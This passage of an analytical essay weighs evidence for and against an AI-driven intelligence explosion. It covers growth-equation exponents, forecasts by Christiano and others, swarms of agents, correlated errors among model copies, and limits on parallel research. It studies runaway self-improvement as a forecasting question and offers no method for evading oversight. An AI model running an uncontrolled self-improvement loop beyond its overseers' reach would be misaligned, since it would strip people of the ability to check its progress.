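A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because in the standard model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1. A value above 1 means that extra researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort and the difficulty of dividing up research as reasons to expect diminishing returns. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the acceleration would vanish, and each doubling would take very slightly longer than the last.

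Changing λ alone would be misleading, however, because the historical record is better evidence for the ratio of the two exponents than for either one. Suppose that software quality doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, and the pace of progress stayed the same. The extra researchers must then have exactly offset the growing difficulty, which makes λ one and a half times β. Each doubling of quality therefore required two-thirds of a doubling in the workforce to keep progress steady. If research were fully automated on fixed chips, each doubling of quality would double the workforce, and progress would speed up.

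Chan and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort and write it as r. Ord uses the same letter for 1 + λ − β, but both versions exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. If the ratio from Chan and colleagues' averages is right but λ is really 1, then β is about 0.72. Progress would still become ten times as fast, but after about 23 months instead of 17. Increasing returns from extra researchers would therefore make the explosion faster, but it doesn't require them as long as r is above 1.

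The evidence that r is above 1 is weaker than the central estimates suggest. Those estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 in the three areas of AI research, but their 90 per cent credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

The estimates may also be too high. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years in which AI companies were rapidly buying more chips, and some of the progress that looks like researchers' work may have depended on those purchases. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when it trains with little. If some of the past progress did depend on buying more chips, r would be lower than the historical figure in a data centre with a fixed stock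 of them.

The existing estimates of r are also uncertain because they use the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers that the chips can run depends on how efficiently a model runs. Nobody knows how closely the two agree. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers in each area. That count misses people in neighbouring fields whose work drove progress, but counting too many fields would include people who contributed nothing.

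Some of the omissions would raise r. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, as well as better scaffolds, which are what Cursor's engineers changed. Chan and colleagues also point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, treating a more capable model as equivalent to some number of ordinary researchers would understate what it adds to research. The same point weakens the case for an explosion that relies only on increasing the number of researchers.

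The equation is least reliable for very large workforces. Economists have checked it against growth of a few per cent a year, and a thousandfold increase in researchers is far outside that range. With λ at 1.40, such an increase would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, which seems implausible for any real laboratory. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting from today's pace of progress, but they still assume the same exponents hold as the workforce grows several hundredfold. Economists who doubt the case for a runaway argue that λ falls well below 1 in large groups, or that research can absorb only a limited number of workers at a time.

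Training data is another constraint. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can replace some of that text by attempting problems and learning from whether they succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result quickly. AI research is similar, since an agent can change a training method, run it and measure the difference. Progress in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive laboratory work. An explosion could therefore produce systems that were superhuman at AI research and mathematics long before they were superhuman at everything.

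Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. They write that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion needs, though newer systems are probably approaching it. They conclude that a coherent route to an explosion exists and is consistent with what researchers know so far, but that much uncertainty remains. They want governments to prepare whether or not an explosion is likely, because the consequences could be so serious. The route looks plausible on their evidence, but the historical estimates are too imprecise to show which of the two invented cases is closer to the truth.

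### How steep the curve could get

If λ stayed above β forever, software quality would become infinite on a particular date. With Chan and colleagues' figures, that date would be about 19 months after full automation and less than two months after progress became ten times as fast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The usual claim is only that software could improve by many orders of magnitude before reaching some limit.

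Ord thinks even this picture makes the steepest growth look easier than it is, because in the equation every small improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, the researchers have to design, train, test and deploy a new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If every generation takes three months, there can be only four in a year, and software quality remains finite on every date, however much each generation improves. Growth can head towards infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

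Training runs are the most obvious obstacle, since Chan and colleagues report that they can currently take three months or more. A company might shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by reaching the same ability with less training, but nobody knows how much time this could save. Even if every generation took three months, software would improve 10,000-fold in a year if each generation were ten times as good as the last.

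Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. This would happen, for example, if the growth rate rose in step with the number of doublings so far. Progress would keep speeding up, but more gradually than in the accelerating case above. The usual equation cannot describe such growth, because any faster-than-exponential growth in that equation reaches infinity in a finite time.

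### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano gave perhaps the most urgent version of the case in November 2026, in the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback. He heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking only for himself. He expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics, with a dramatic speed-up in 2027 and 2028. The result could be billions of agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best humans at almost everything.

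His main evidence comes from mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. But it also attracts more attention and investment, because automating AI research is a major goal of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

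A surge in mathematics shows that AI can raise the output of a whole research field very quickly once it becomes good enough. That could be a one-off jump, since most new theorems do nothing to improve the AI systems that proved them. A similar surge in machine learning could feed on itself, because its discoveries could improve those systems. It could still be slower than the surge in mathematics, because a new training method usually has to be tried on scarce chips, while a computer can check a formal proof without running an experiment.

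The forecast of billions of AIs covers a longer period than the forecast of a speed-up. BetaKit reports that Christiano placed them four years away, if progress since 2018 is any guide. Chan and colleagues' figures imply a similar number sooner. Nine doublings would make software 512 times as efficient, and if all of that gain went into running more copies, their 20 million AI researchers would become about 10 billion. That would still take 17 months from full automation, and the exponents would have to hold throughout.

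In *Paul Christiano*, an interview for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. Other forecasters who take the possibility seriously disagree about its timing. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reports that the forecasting group AI Futures Project now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

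In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) gives the views of two people who have argued about the subject for years. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI systems more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. thezvi describes both Christiano's predictions and the AI Futures Project's new dates as reactions to one report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, so those forecasts are not independent evidence.

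Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 through this kind of self-improvement, but in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he also says that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. A human researcher who spends a year on a problem is much better at it by the end. If agents cannot learn from their work in the same way, the data centre would hold the equivalent of fewer researchers than its daily token count implies.

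## The case that organisation itself makes a collective more intelligent

Evans and colleagues argue that how agents are organised matters more than how many a data centre could run. They cite the history of intelligence and experiments on reasoning models as evidence.

### The argument from history

Evans and colleagues argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit rather than better individual brains. They write that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

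Evans and colleagues see language models as the next step because the models learn from the text that people have written for one another. They also expect large groups of agents to need institutions. A court works because the roles of judge and attorney are well defined, regardless of who fills them, and agents could fill similar roles. Social scientists have studied team size, hierarchy and conflict for a century, but Evans and colleagues find that almost none of this research has been applied to AI reasoning.

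The primate example doesn't fit their argument well. It comes from the "social brain" hypothesis, which says that living in groups favoured the evolution of more capable individuals, so that leap came partly from better brains. The later examples are stronger. They show that organisation can greatly increase what a population can do, but not that it can do so suddenly, since writing and bureaucracy took centuries to have their effects. Agents could reorganise much faster, as Cursor's swarm did between one run and the next.

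Human history may also be a poor guide to which kind of improvement will matter most for AI. Genewein and colleagues compare three kinds: changes to the design of the mind itself (genes in people, code in AI), the accumulation of knowledge, and the division of labour. They illustrate the last with Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even if he had had every textbook. Human genes change slowly, so most recent human progress came from knowledge and cooperation. Developers can change an AI system's code quickly, so redesigning the individual could matter much more for AI than it did for people.

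The network scientist Petter Holme distrusts the whole analogy with human society. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to Evans and colleagues on his blog, he points out that groups also produce collective stupidity, and gives the public debate about AI and the diminishing returns in academic science as examples. He raises the possibility that collective intelligence brought human knowledge to its present level but stupidity now cancels it out, and that agents that learned from people would reach the same limit. He would prefer researchers to stop arguing from human society at all, though he admits that he has just done so himself.

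Diminishing returns in science are weak evidence of stupidity, because the growth equation already accounts for them in other ways. But they do support Holme's narrower point that progress doesn't increase in proportion to the number of minds added to a collective.

Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. They do not predict a sealed runaway in one building, and they warn that policies aimed at stopping a single runaway mind may target a technology that never exists. They want people and AI systems to check one another's power. In their broad sense of the term, the explosion has already begun. A swarm in a data centre would be a much more limited society than the one they describe, because it would lack the users, rival firms and courts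 that correct many mistakes in human society.

### Debate inside a single model

The main experimental support for their view comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, then used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in the working. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question followed by an answer, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective. In the working for one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five distinct voices, including a sceptic who rechecked the assumptions.

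Kim and colleagues tested whether these conversational habits improve the answers, using a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent.

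Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its work and set subgoals more often. Kim and colleagues estimate that such habits account for a little over a fifth of the effect. In a separate experiment, small models began to question themselves even though training rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers.

Evans and colleagues write that inner debate causally accounts for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. That claim goes further than the steering experiment supports, since the experiment changed one feature of one small model on one arithmetic game. A person working alone also asks questions and changes her mind, and whether that makes her a society is partly a matter of interpretation.

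All the voices in the model's reasoning come from the same weights, which suggests that copies of one model could disagree usefully. But if a single agent can hold the debate in its own reasoning, it may get much of the benefit without starting other agents.

### From separate services to a group agent

The idea that superintelligence might consist of many limited parts is older than today's agents. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent.

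Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, no single agent meets that standard, but a network of agents with complementary skills does. In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary.

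The example depends on how the designer distributed the tools. A single agent that could search, read documents and run code might write the same report, and many agents can already do all three. Tomašev and colleagues make a better argument for specialists, based on cost. The best general model is too expensive for most tasks, so customers will often choose a cheaper specialist that is good enough. This creates demand for systems that send each task to the right agent.

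Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, as skills accumulate across the network, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better orchestrator. People might fail to notice either, because there would be no single system to test. They propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A network whose members included people hired for physical work or narrow expert tasks would still count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives.

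Genewein and colleagues start where Tomašev and colleagues finish, with agents that each match a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Many of these agents might combine into a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, which might be superintelligent even if no member was. By their standard, a superintelligent system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who had ten years and the technology of 2010 to work on the same problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

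This version of the argument comes closer to an explosion in one data centre than the society Evans and colleagues imagine does, because a group agent could form under one operator's orchestration as well as in an open market. But Genewein and colleagues say that researchers understand little about how new abilities emerge in such systems. They attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that specialisation brings. Today's AI collectives often gain from parallel work, but their specialisation is often superficial. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much copies of one model can gain from working together when they differ only in their prompts.

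### Advantages of being digital

Both Google DeepMind papers predict that agents will cooperate more easily than people, because agents can communicate faster, one coordinator can reach all of them, and they can be copies of one model.

Fast communication is the least developed of these advantages in practice. Genewein and colleagues note that digital agents can record everything they see and do for others to replay, and that identical agents could pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. But current swarms mostly exchange text. Each message takes up space in the receiving agent's context window, so an agent can be sent far more than it can process.

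The form of the messages also matters. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that a single agent was more efficient than groups that debated in free text. Structured messages on a shared board supported larger groups, provided the agents' errors were not too similar. The most effective form of communication supported between five and ten agents. Genewein and colleagues also report N. Lawrence's argument that slow communication has benefits. In Lawrence's view, people can exchange so little information that they have had to develop compact models of the world and of one another, which machines with fast connections might never need to do.

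A coordinator that could talk to every agent would need fewer layers of management, but it would still have to read the replies. If it can hold 200,000 tokens and each agent sends a 500-token report (invented figures, in line with the earlier example), it can consider 400 reports at once. A swarm of a million agents would then need two layers of coordinators between the top one and the workers, while a company of the same size with one manager for every ten people would need five. This matches the much shallower hierarchy that Genewein and colleagues expect, though every layer would still lose information. The operator could copy the top coordinator so that the copies talked to all the agents at the same time, but the copies would then have to combine what they had heard.

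The coordinator may also need to be exceptionally capable. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* for building AI from limited specialists because people can restrict and check each one. They warn that an orchestrator with broad abilities and access to everything would recreate the single powerful model at a higher level. Their concern is safety, but the point also weakens the claim that organisation can replace individual intelligence. Cursor similarly found that its swarms needed the best models to divide the work and make the main design decisions.

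Copying has the clearest practical value. Genewein and colleagues describe training one specialist on the equivalent of many lifetimes of experience and then running as many copies as the work needs. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one model should be less likely to work at cross-purposes. Shared weights don't guarantee this, since the planners in Cursor's old swarm ran on the same model and still kept reversing one another's changes.

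### Copies share their mistakes

If a model misunderstands a problem, its copies are likely to misunderstand it too. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, studied this in tasks where agents had to work out what their teammates wanted or how they would interpret a hint. One task was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They measured how often three copies of a model observing the same teammate all drew the wrong conclusion.

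| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three would be wrong if their errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three are wrong | 16% | 9% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model, made far fewer mistakes than GPT-5.4-mini, but extra copies did little to catch the mistakes that remained. When one copy of Opus was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four-fifths of the time, compared with about half the time for GPT-5.4-mini. These tests measured how well the models read their teammates, and the pattern could be weaker in research or programming. Beaumaster and Schrater found a milder version of the pattern in people.

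A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large group. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites the work of Kish (1965) for it. Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the n estimates is only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

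effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. A million are worth 5, and adding more cannot raise the figure further.

The formula applies only when agents answer the same question. If each agent reads a different company's accounts, the swarm gains from dividing the work even though its members think alike. Copies can also help by trying many solutions if a computer can reliably recognise a correct one, as it can with a formal proof. They would still all fail if the problem required an idea none of them was likely to have.

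Beaumaster and Schrater show that shared errors can be useful. Suppose two agents are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If a project fails when either agent is wrong, it fails 36 per cent of the time when their errors are independent and 20 per cent when they are identical. If it fails only when both are wrong, the figures are 4 per cent for independent errors and 20 per cent for identical ones. Copies are well suited to a chain of work in which every part must be right, but they make poor reviewers of one another. This weakness matters for a swarm that improves AI systems, because it would have to catch its own mistakes before building on them.

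### Making the agents different

An operator could try to make a society of agents more varied by changing their prompts, their training or the models they run on. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested the effect of varying prompts and models on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. Groups of up to 16 agents voted on each answer. The best average score for identical agents was 65.5 per cent. Different prompts raised it only to 66.0, different models to 71.5, and both together to 76.9. Two agents with different prompts and models scored 67.7 per cent, more than 16 identical agents.

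This is good evidence that variety can help more than adding agents, but the gain may be overstated. Yang and colleagues compared the mixed groups with the average of three single-model groups, so the mixed groups may have done better partly because they included the strongest model. All three models were also small by current standards. Variety delayed the point at which extra agents stopped helping, but only from about four agents to about eight, which is far from showing that a million agents would form a diverse society.

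Agents given different roles can still think much alike. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three personas, an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic, judged whether evidence supported a claim. The advocate's and expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's, at 0.52 overall and 0.29 on one of the harder sets of questions. But the system took a majority vote before the sceptic could use its veto, so the other two could outvote it even when it had noticed something they missed.

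Mixing models works better on some tasks than others. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) measured the correlations between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. On a molecule task, the correlations were between −0.20 and −0.45, so one model might do well where another did badly. On the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding a short route through many points, they were between 0.38 and 0.50.

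Using several companies' models doesn't guarantee variety either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites findings that this overlap is greater among more capable models. If that continues, variety will become harder to obtain as the agents improve. An operator with one leading model would also have to decide whether the extra variety justified running weaker models on some of its chips.

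Training agents on different material might produce deeper differences than prompts can, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. Running differently trained agents would also be less convenient than running identical copies.

A varied group still has to make use of its differences. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group discussions with discussions among three AI agents. In the main task, a logic puzzle, participants chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Mixing models improved the average result by giving the agents more varied starting answers, and had no further effect once the analysis controlled for that variety.

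When just one of the three agents started with the right answer, the group's average score ended below that agent's starting score in about half the discussions. The AI groups followed the majority more and settled on an answer earlier than people did. Often an agent never mentioned a card that only it had chosen.

In six of the eight combinations of models, the AI groups improved on their best member's first answer more often than human groups did, though the models were again fairly small. Evans and colleagues want designers to build constructive conflict into groups of agents, and these results suggest that agents won't supply enough of it by themselves. Tak and colleagues also tried remedies from research on human groups, but these remedies brought only modest improvements.

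## The case that more agents buy speed with falling returns

Agents in a swarm can only help one another with work that can be divided, however varied the agents are. Sceptics about a coordination explosion base their case on this limit. They accept that a data centre could run millions of AI researchers and that a large group would finish many jobs sooner than a small one. But they argue that each added agent would save less time than the one before, and that eventually most of the extra agents would contribute almost nothing.

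### Old limits on dividing work

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the basic limit in 1967, when engineers were debating whether to build computers with many processors. Suppose one agent needs 100 hours for a job, and five of those hours are spent on steps that must happen one after another. A hundred agents can share the other 95 hours, which cuts the job to just under six hours. A thousand agents cut it to about five hours and six minutes. No number of agents can cut it below five hours, so the job can never run more than 20 times as fast.

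Even a tiny serial share wastes a lot of capacity. *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* (Kale, 2019) describes a program that is 99 per cent parallel. On 100 machines it runs only about 50 times as fast as on one, so about half the capacity is wasted.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to science. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, the whole speeds up by this factor:

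speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Making 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the whole by only about 65 per cent, because the other 60 per cent takes as long as before. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic, since it assumes that the bottlenecks don't change. Agents might avoid a slow step, for example by replacing a laboratory test with a simulation. A laboratory with more agents could also take on more projects at once, even if it couldn't finish any one sooner.

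Amdahl's law leaves out any extra time that dividing the work takes. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that this extra time can exceed the time saved. Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, someone has to divide the work again, and more people have to keep one another informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 20 people form 190. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack could have formed about 720,000 pairs.

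Part of Brooks's argument is weaker for agents, because a new copy can start with the same weights and notes as the other copies and so needs little training. But coordination still takes time. An orchestrator reduces the number of conversations by having workers report only to it, but each report leaves something out. The conflicts in Cursor's old swarm show that agents can get in one another's way much faster than programmers can.

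How much these limits matter depends on the research. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a crash programme to build AGI would become feasible, notes that extra resources help most when there are several promising approaches to try at once and results come back quickly. They help less when each sub-problem depends on the one before, or when training takes a long time. AI research includes both kinds of work. Agents can test many small changes to a training method side by side, but a large training run may take months.

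### Ord's estimate for swarms

The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures these losses. Understanding AI reports Ord's estimate that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in 2026. He says this closely matches economists' estimates for human teams. OpenAI presents the model's "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents, as a way to finish complex tasks faster.

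For a single task, λ describes how the time to finish falls as the team grows. If k agents work k^λ times as fast as one, λ can be calculated by timing two teams of different sizes on the same job and dividing the logarithm of the speed-up by the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. Suppose one agent takes ten hours and a hundred agents take one hour. The team is 100 times as large and works 10 times as fast, so λ is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5. The hundred agents use 100 agent-hours on a job that one agent could do in ten. Ord describes this trade-off, in which a team finishes sooner but usually uses more hours of labour in total.

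The table compares the speed-ups his range implies with those that Amdahl's law allows when 5 per cent of a job is serial.

| Agents | Amdahl's law, 5% serial | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 times | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 16.8 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 | 19.6 times | 32 times | 126 times |
| 10,000 | 20 times | 100 times | 630 times |
| 1,000,000 | 20 times | 1,000 times | 16,000 times |

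10,000 agents would work between 100 and about 630 times as fast as one, so each would contribute on average only 1 to 6 per cent of what it could do alone. A swarm a hundred times larger would be only 10 to 25 times as fast as that.

These are still very large gains. According to Naam, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, with about 10,000 agents, took 88 hours. OpenAI used a more powerful model than GPT-5.6 Sol, but if Ord's range applied to that model, one agent would have needed between one year and a little over six. This assumes that a single agent would eventually have found the answer. If not, the swarm added ability as well as speed, and λ does not measure the added ability.

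A λ below 1 would not by itself rule out a runaway, which depends on how λ compares with the difficulty exponent, β. If the ratio between the two from Chan and colleagues' averages is right and λ is 0.7, then β is about 0.5. Progress would then become ten times as fast about 32 months after full automation, compared with 17 months on their own figures. With a λ of 0.5, it would take about 44 months.

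That conclusion depends on agents dividing research as well as the people in the historical data did. If human researchers had a λ of 0.7 and agents managed only 0.5, the remaining problems would be just as hard, so β would stay at about 0.5 and the acceleration would vanish. The case for a runaway therefore depends less on whether λ is below 1 than on how well agents share work compared with human teams. Ord finds that the two are similar, in which case the argument still holds but the runaway would be slower. His range is wide enough, however, that agents could be either better or worse than human teams.

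### Naam's ladder of returns

Naam thinks returns fall much more steeply than this when agents face harder problems. He arranges the possibilities as a ladder:

| Returns | What it takes to get more output |
|---|---|
| Better than linear | Less than twice the input doubles output |
| Linear | Twice the input doubles output |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 4 times the input doubles output |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | 32 times the input doubles output |
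| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 1,024 times the input doubles output |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase in input adds the same fixed amount |
| Worse than logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before |

Independent jobs, such as translating a thousand separate documents, can have linear returns. Chan and colleagues' exponent, λ, of 1.40 implies better than linear returns. With that exponent, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress about 630 times as fast, compared with only 1.6 times as fast with an exponent of 0.1. Naam argues that the clearest evidence suggests that as teams of agents grow, the difficulty of the problems they can solve rises logarithmically or more slowly.

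He also cites OpenAI's internal figures. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 60 per cent, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1. This is weak evidence about swarms, because researchers use tokens for many things besides experiments, which also need chips. But it does show that AI activity can grow far more than useful work.

Naam concludes that logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain a loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of the workforce adds half the original pace of research, so that the pace goes from 1 to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Suppose also that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next four take 16, 24, 38 and 64 months. Although the workforce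 keeps doubling, each step takes longer because the research required doubles while the pace rises by only a fixed amount.

The outcome depends heavily on how much more research each doubling of software efficiency takes than the last. If the increase were only 10 per cent, progress would speed up at first, with the ninth and tenth doublings taking about five months each. It would then slow down, and the thirtieth doubling would take slightly longer than the first. By that point the software would be a billion times as efficient as at the start. Naam is right that logarithmic returns rule out a loop that accelerates forever, but on some assumptions they still allow enormous gains before progress slows.

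Naam separates speed from what he calls intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems, and he accepts that more agents help with speed. The growth equation for the loop depends on the speed of research, but his evidence is how well teams score on hard tests, which is a different measure. If a test has a maximum score, a team's results must level off as they approach it. Research has no such maximum, so a flat score does not prove that progress is equally flat.

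Naam replies that speed on familiar problems may not be enough. He thinks parallel agents can help search through possible settings for an AI model. But he thinks a self-sustaining loop probably needs conceptual breakthroughs, which more copies of today's models seem unlikely to make repeatedly. He acknowledges that there is little data on large teams and says the returns could improve. His earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the whole software loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

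### A ceiling on useful researchers

With a constant λ, even a low one, a laboratory could reach any speed by adding enough researchers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

Trammell starts by distinguishing making goods from making discoveries. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing everything twice. But a laboratory that doubles its researchers might make the same discovery twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

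He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but without one, adding engineers cannot remove the wait for test results.

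The parallelisation ceiling is the largest number of researchers whose work can usefully be divided and recombined at a given time. Trammell calls the tools and methods that determine it "parallelization technology". His example is Anthropic's work on teams of agents, which lets a project use more computing power productively at once. Cursor's redesign of its swarm is another example, since it let many agents change the same code without constantly undoing one another's work.

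In Trammell's model, whichever is scarcer limits research: the researchers, or the means of using them in parallel. Let N be the number of researchers, as before, and P the ceiling. With his rule, the growth equation from the case for a runaway becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ min(N, P)^λ × A^(−β)

Here min(N, P) is the smaller of N and P. The equation works as before up to the ceiling, beyond which extra researchers add nothing. If a data centre ran the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate but could use only one million productively, the other 19 million would not change the pace.

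The standard equation, which Davidson and Eth used in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, has no P. Trammell thinks omitting it did little harm in the past, because a shortage of researchers usually slowed technological progress more than difficulty in using them did. Full automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers much faster than the tools for coordinating them improve.

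### Why AI research has a ceiling

Trammell shows that no laboratory could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. If each of a model's 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) could have only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a cube so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better when they know how earlier ones turned out.

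Trammell identifies two practical bottlenecks. One is serial depth, the number of steps in a task that must wait for earlier steps. A model learns through a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the weights the last one produced. More chips let a laboratory do more training runs at once, but shortening any one run takes technological advances such as faster chips. If a research programme needs 20 three-day experiments, each based on the last, it will take 60 days whether ten agents work on it or ten million.

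The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out across the promising directions and combine what they find. Trammell says that only a finite number can do this at any moment, and that raising that number is itself a research problem with the same constraints.

A swarm could probably relieve the coordination bottleneck faster than the serial bottleneck. Agents can rewrite a scaffold and test it the same day, while faster chips may take years to design and manufacture. Better algorithms might reduce the number of steps in a training run, but discovering them would take experiments that also have steps that must run in sequence.

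Replacing people with agents could also raise the ceiling sharply. Trammell thinks agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, so he allows for a large one-time jump in how well researchers work in parallel. If, to use invented figures, a human laboratory can make good use of 5,000 researchers and an automated one can use 5 million, then with a λ of 0.5 the pace of research would rise about 32-fold. The pace would then rise further only if the ceiling kept rising fast enough.

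### Three possible outcomes

What happens after the jump depends on how quickly the ceiling rises as technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the means of working in parallel improve at least as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, the standard result survives and progress accelerates as before.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
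- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The outcome of the growth equation depends on whether the ceiling rises fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. The earlier accelerating example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, illustrates the three cases. The chips are fixed, so each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce. Suppose the ceiling starts level with the workforce and the first doubling takes 12 months.

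| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software quality | Fifth doubling | All five doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
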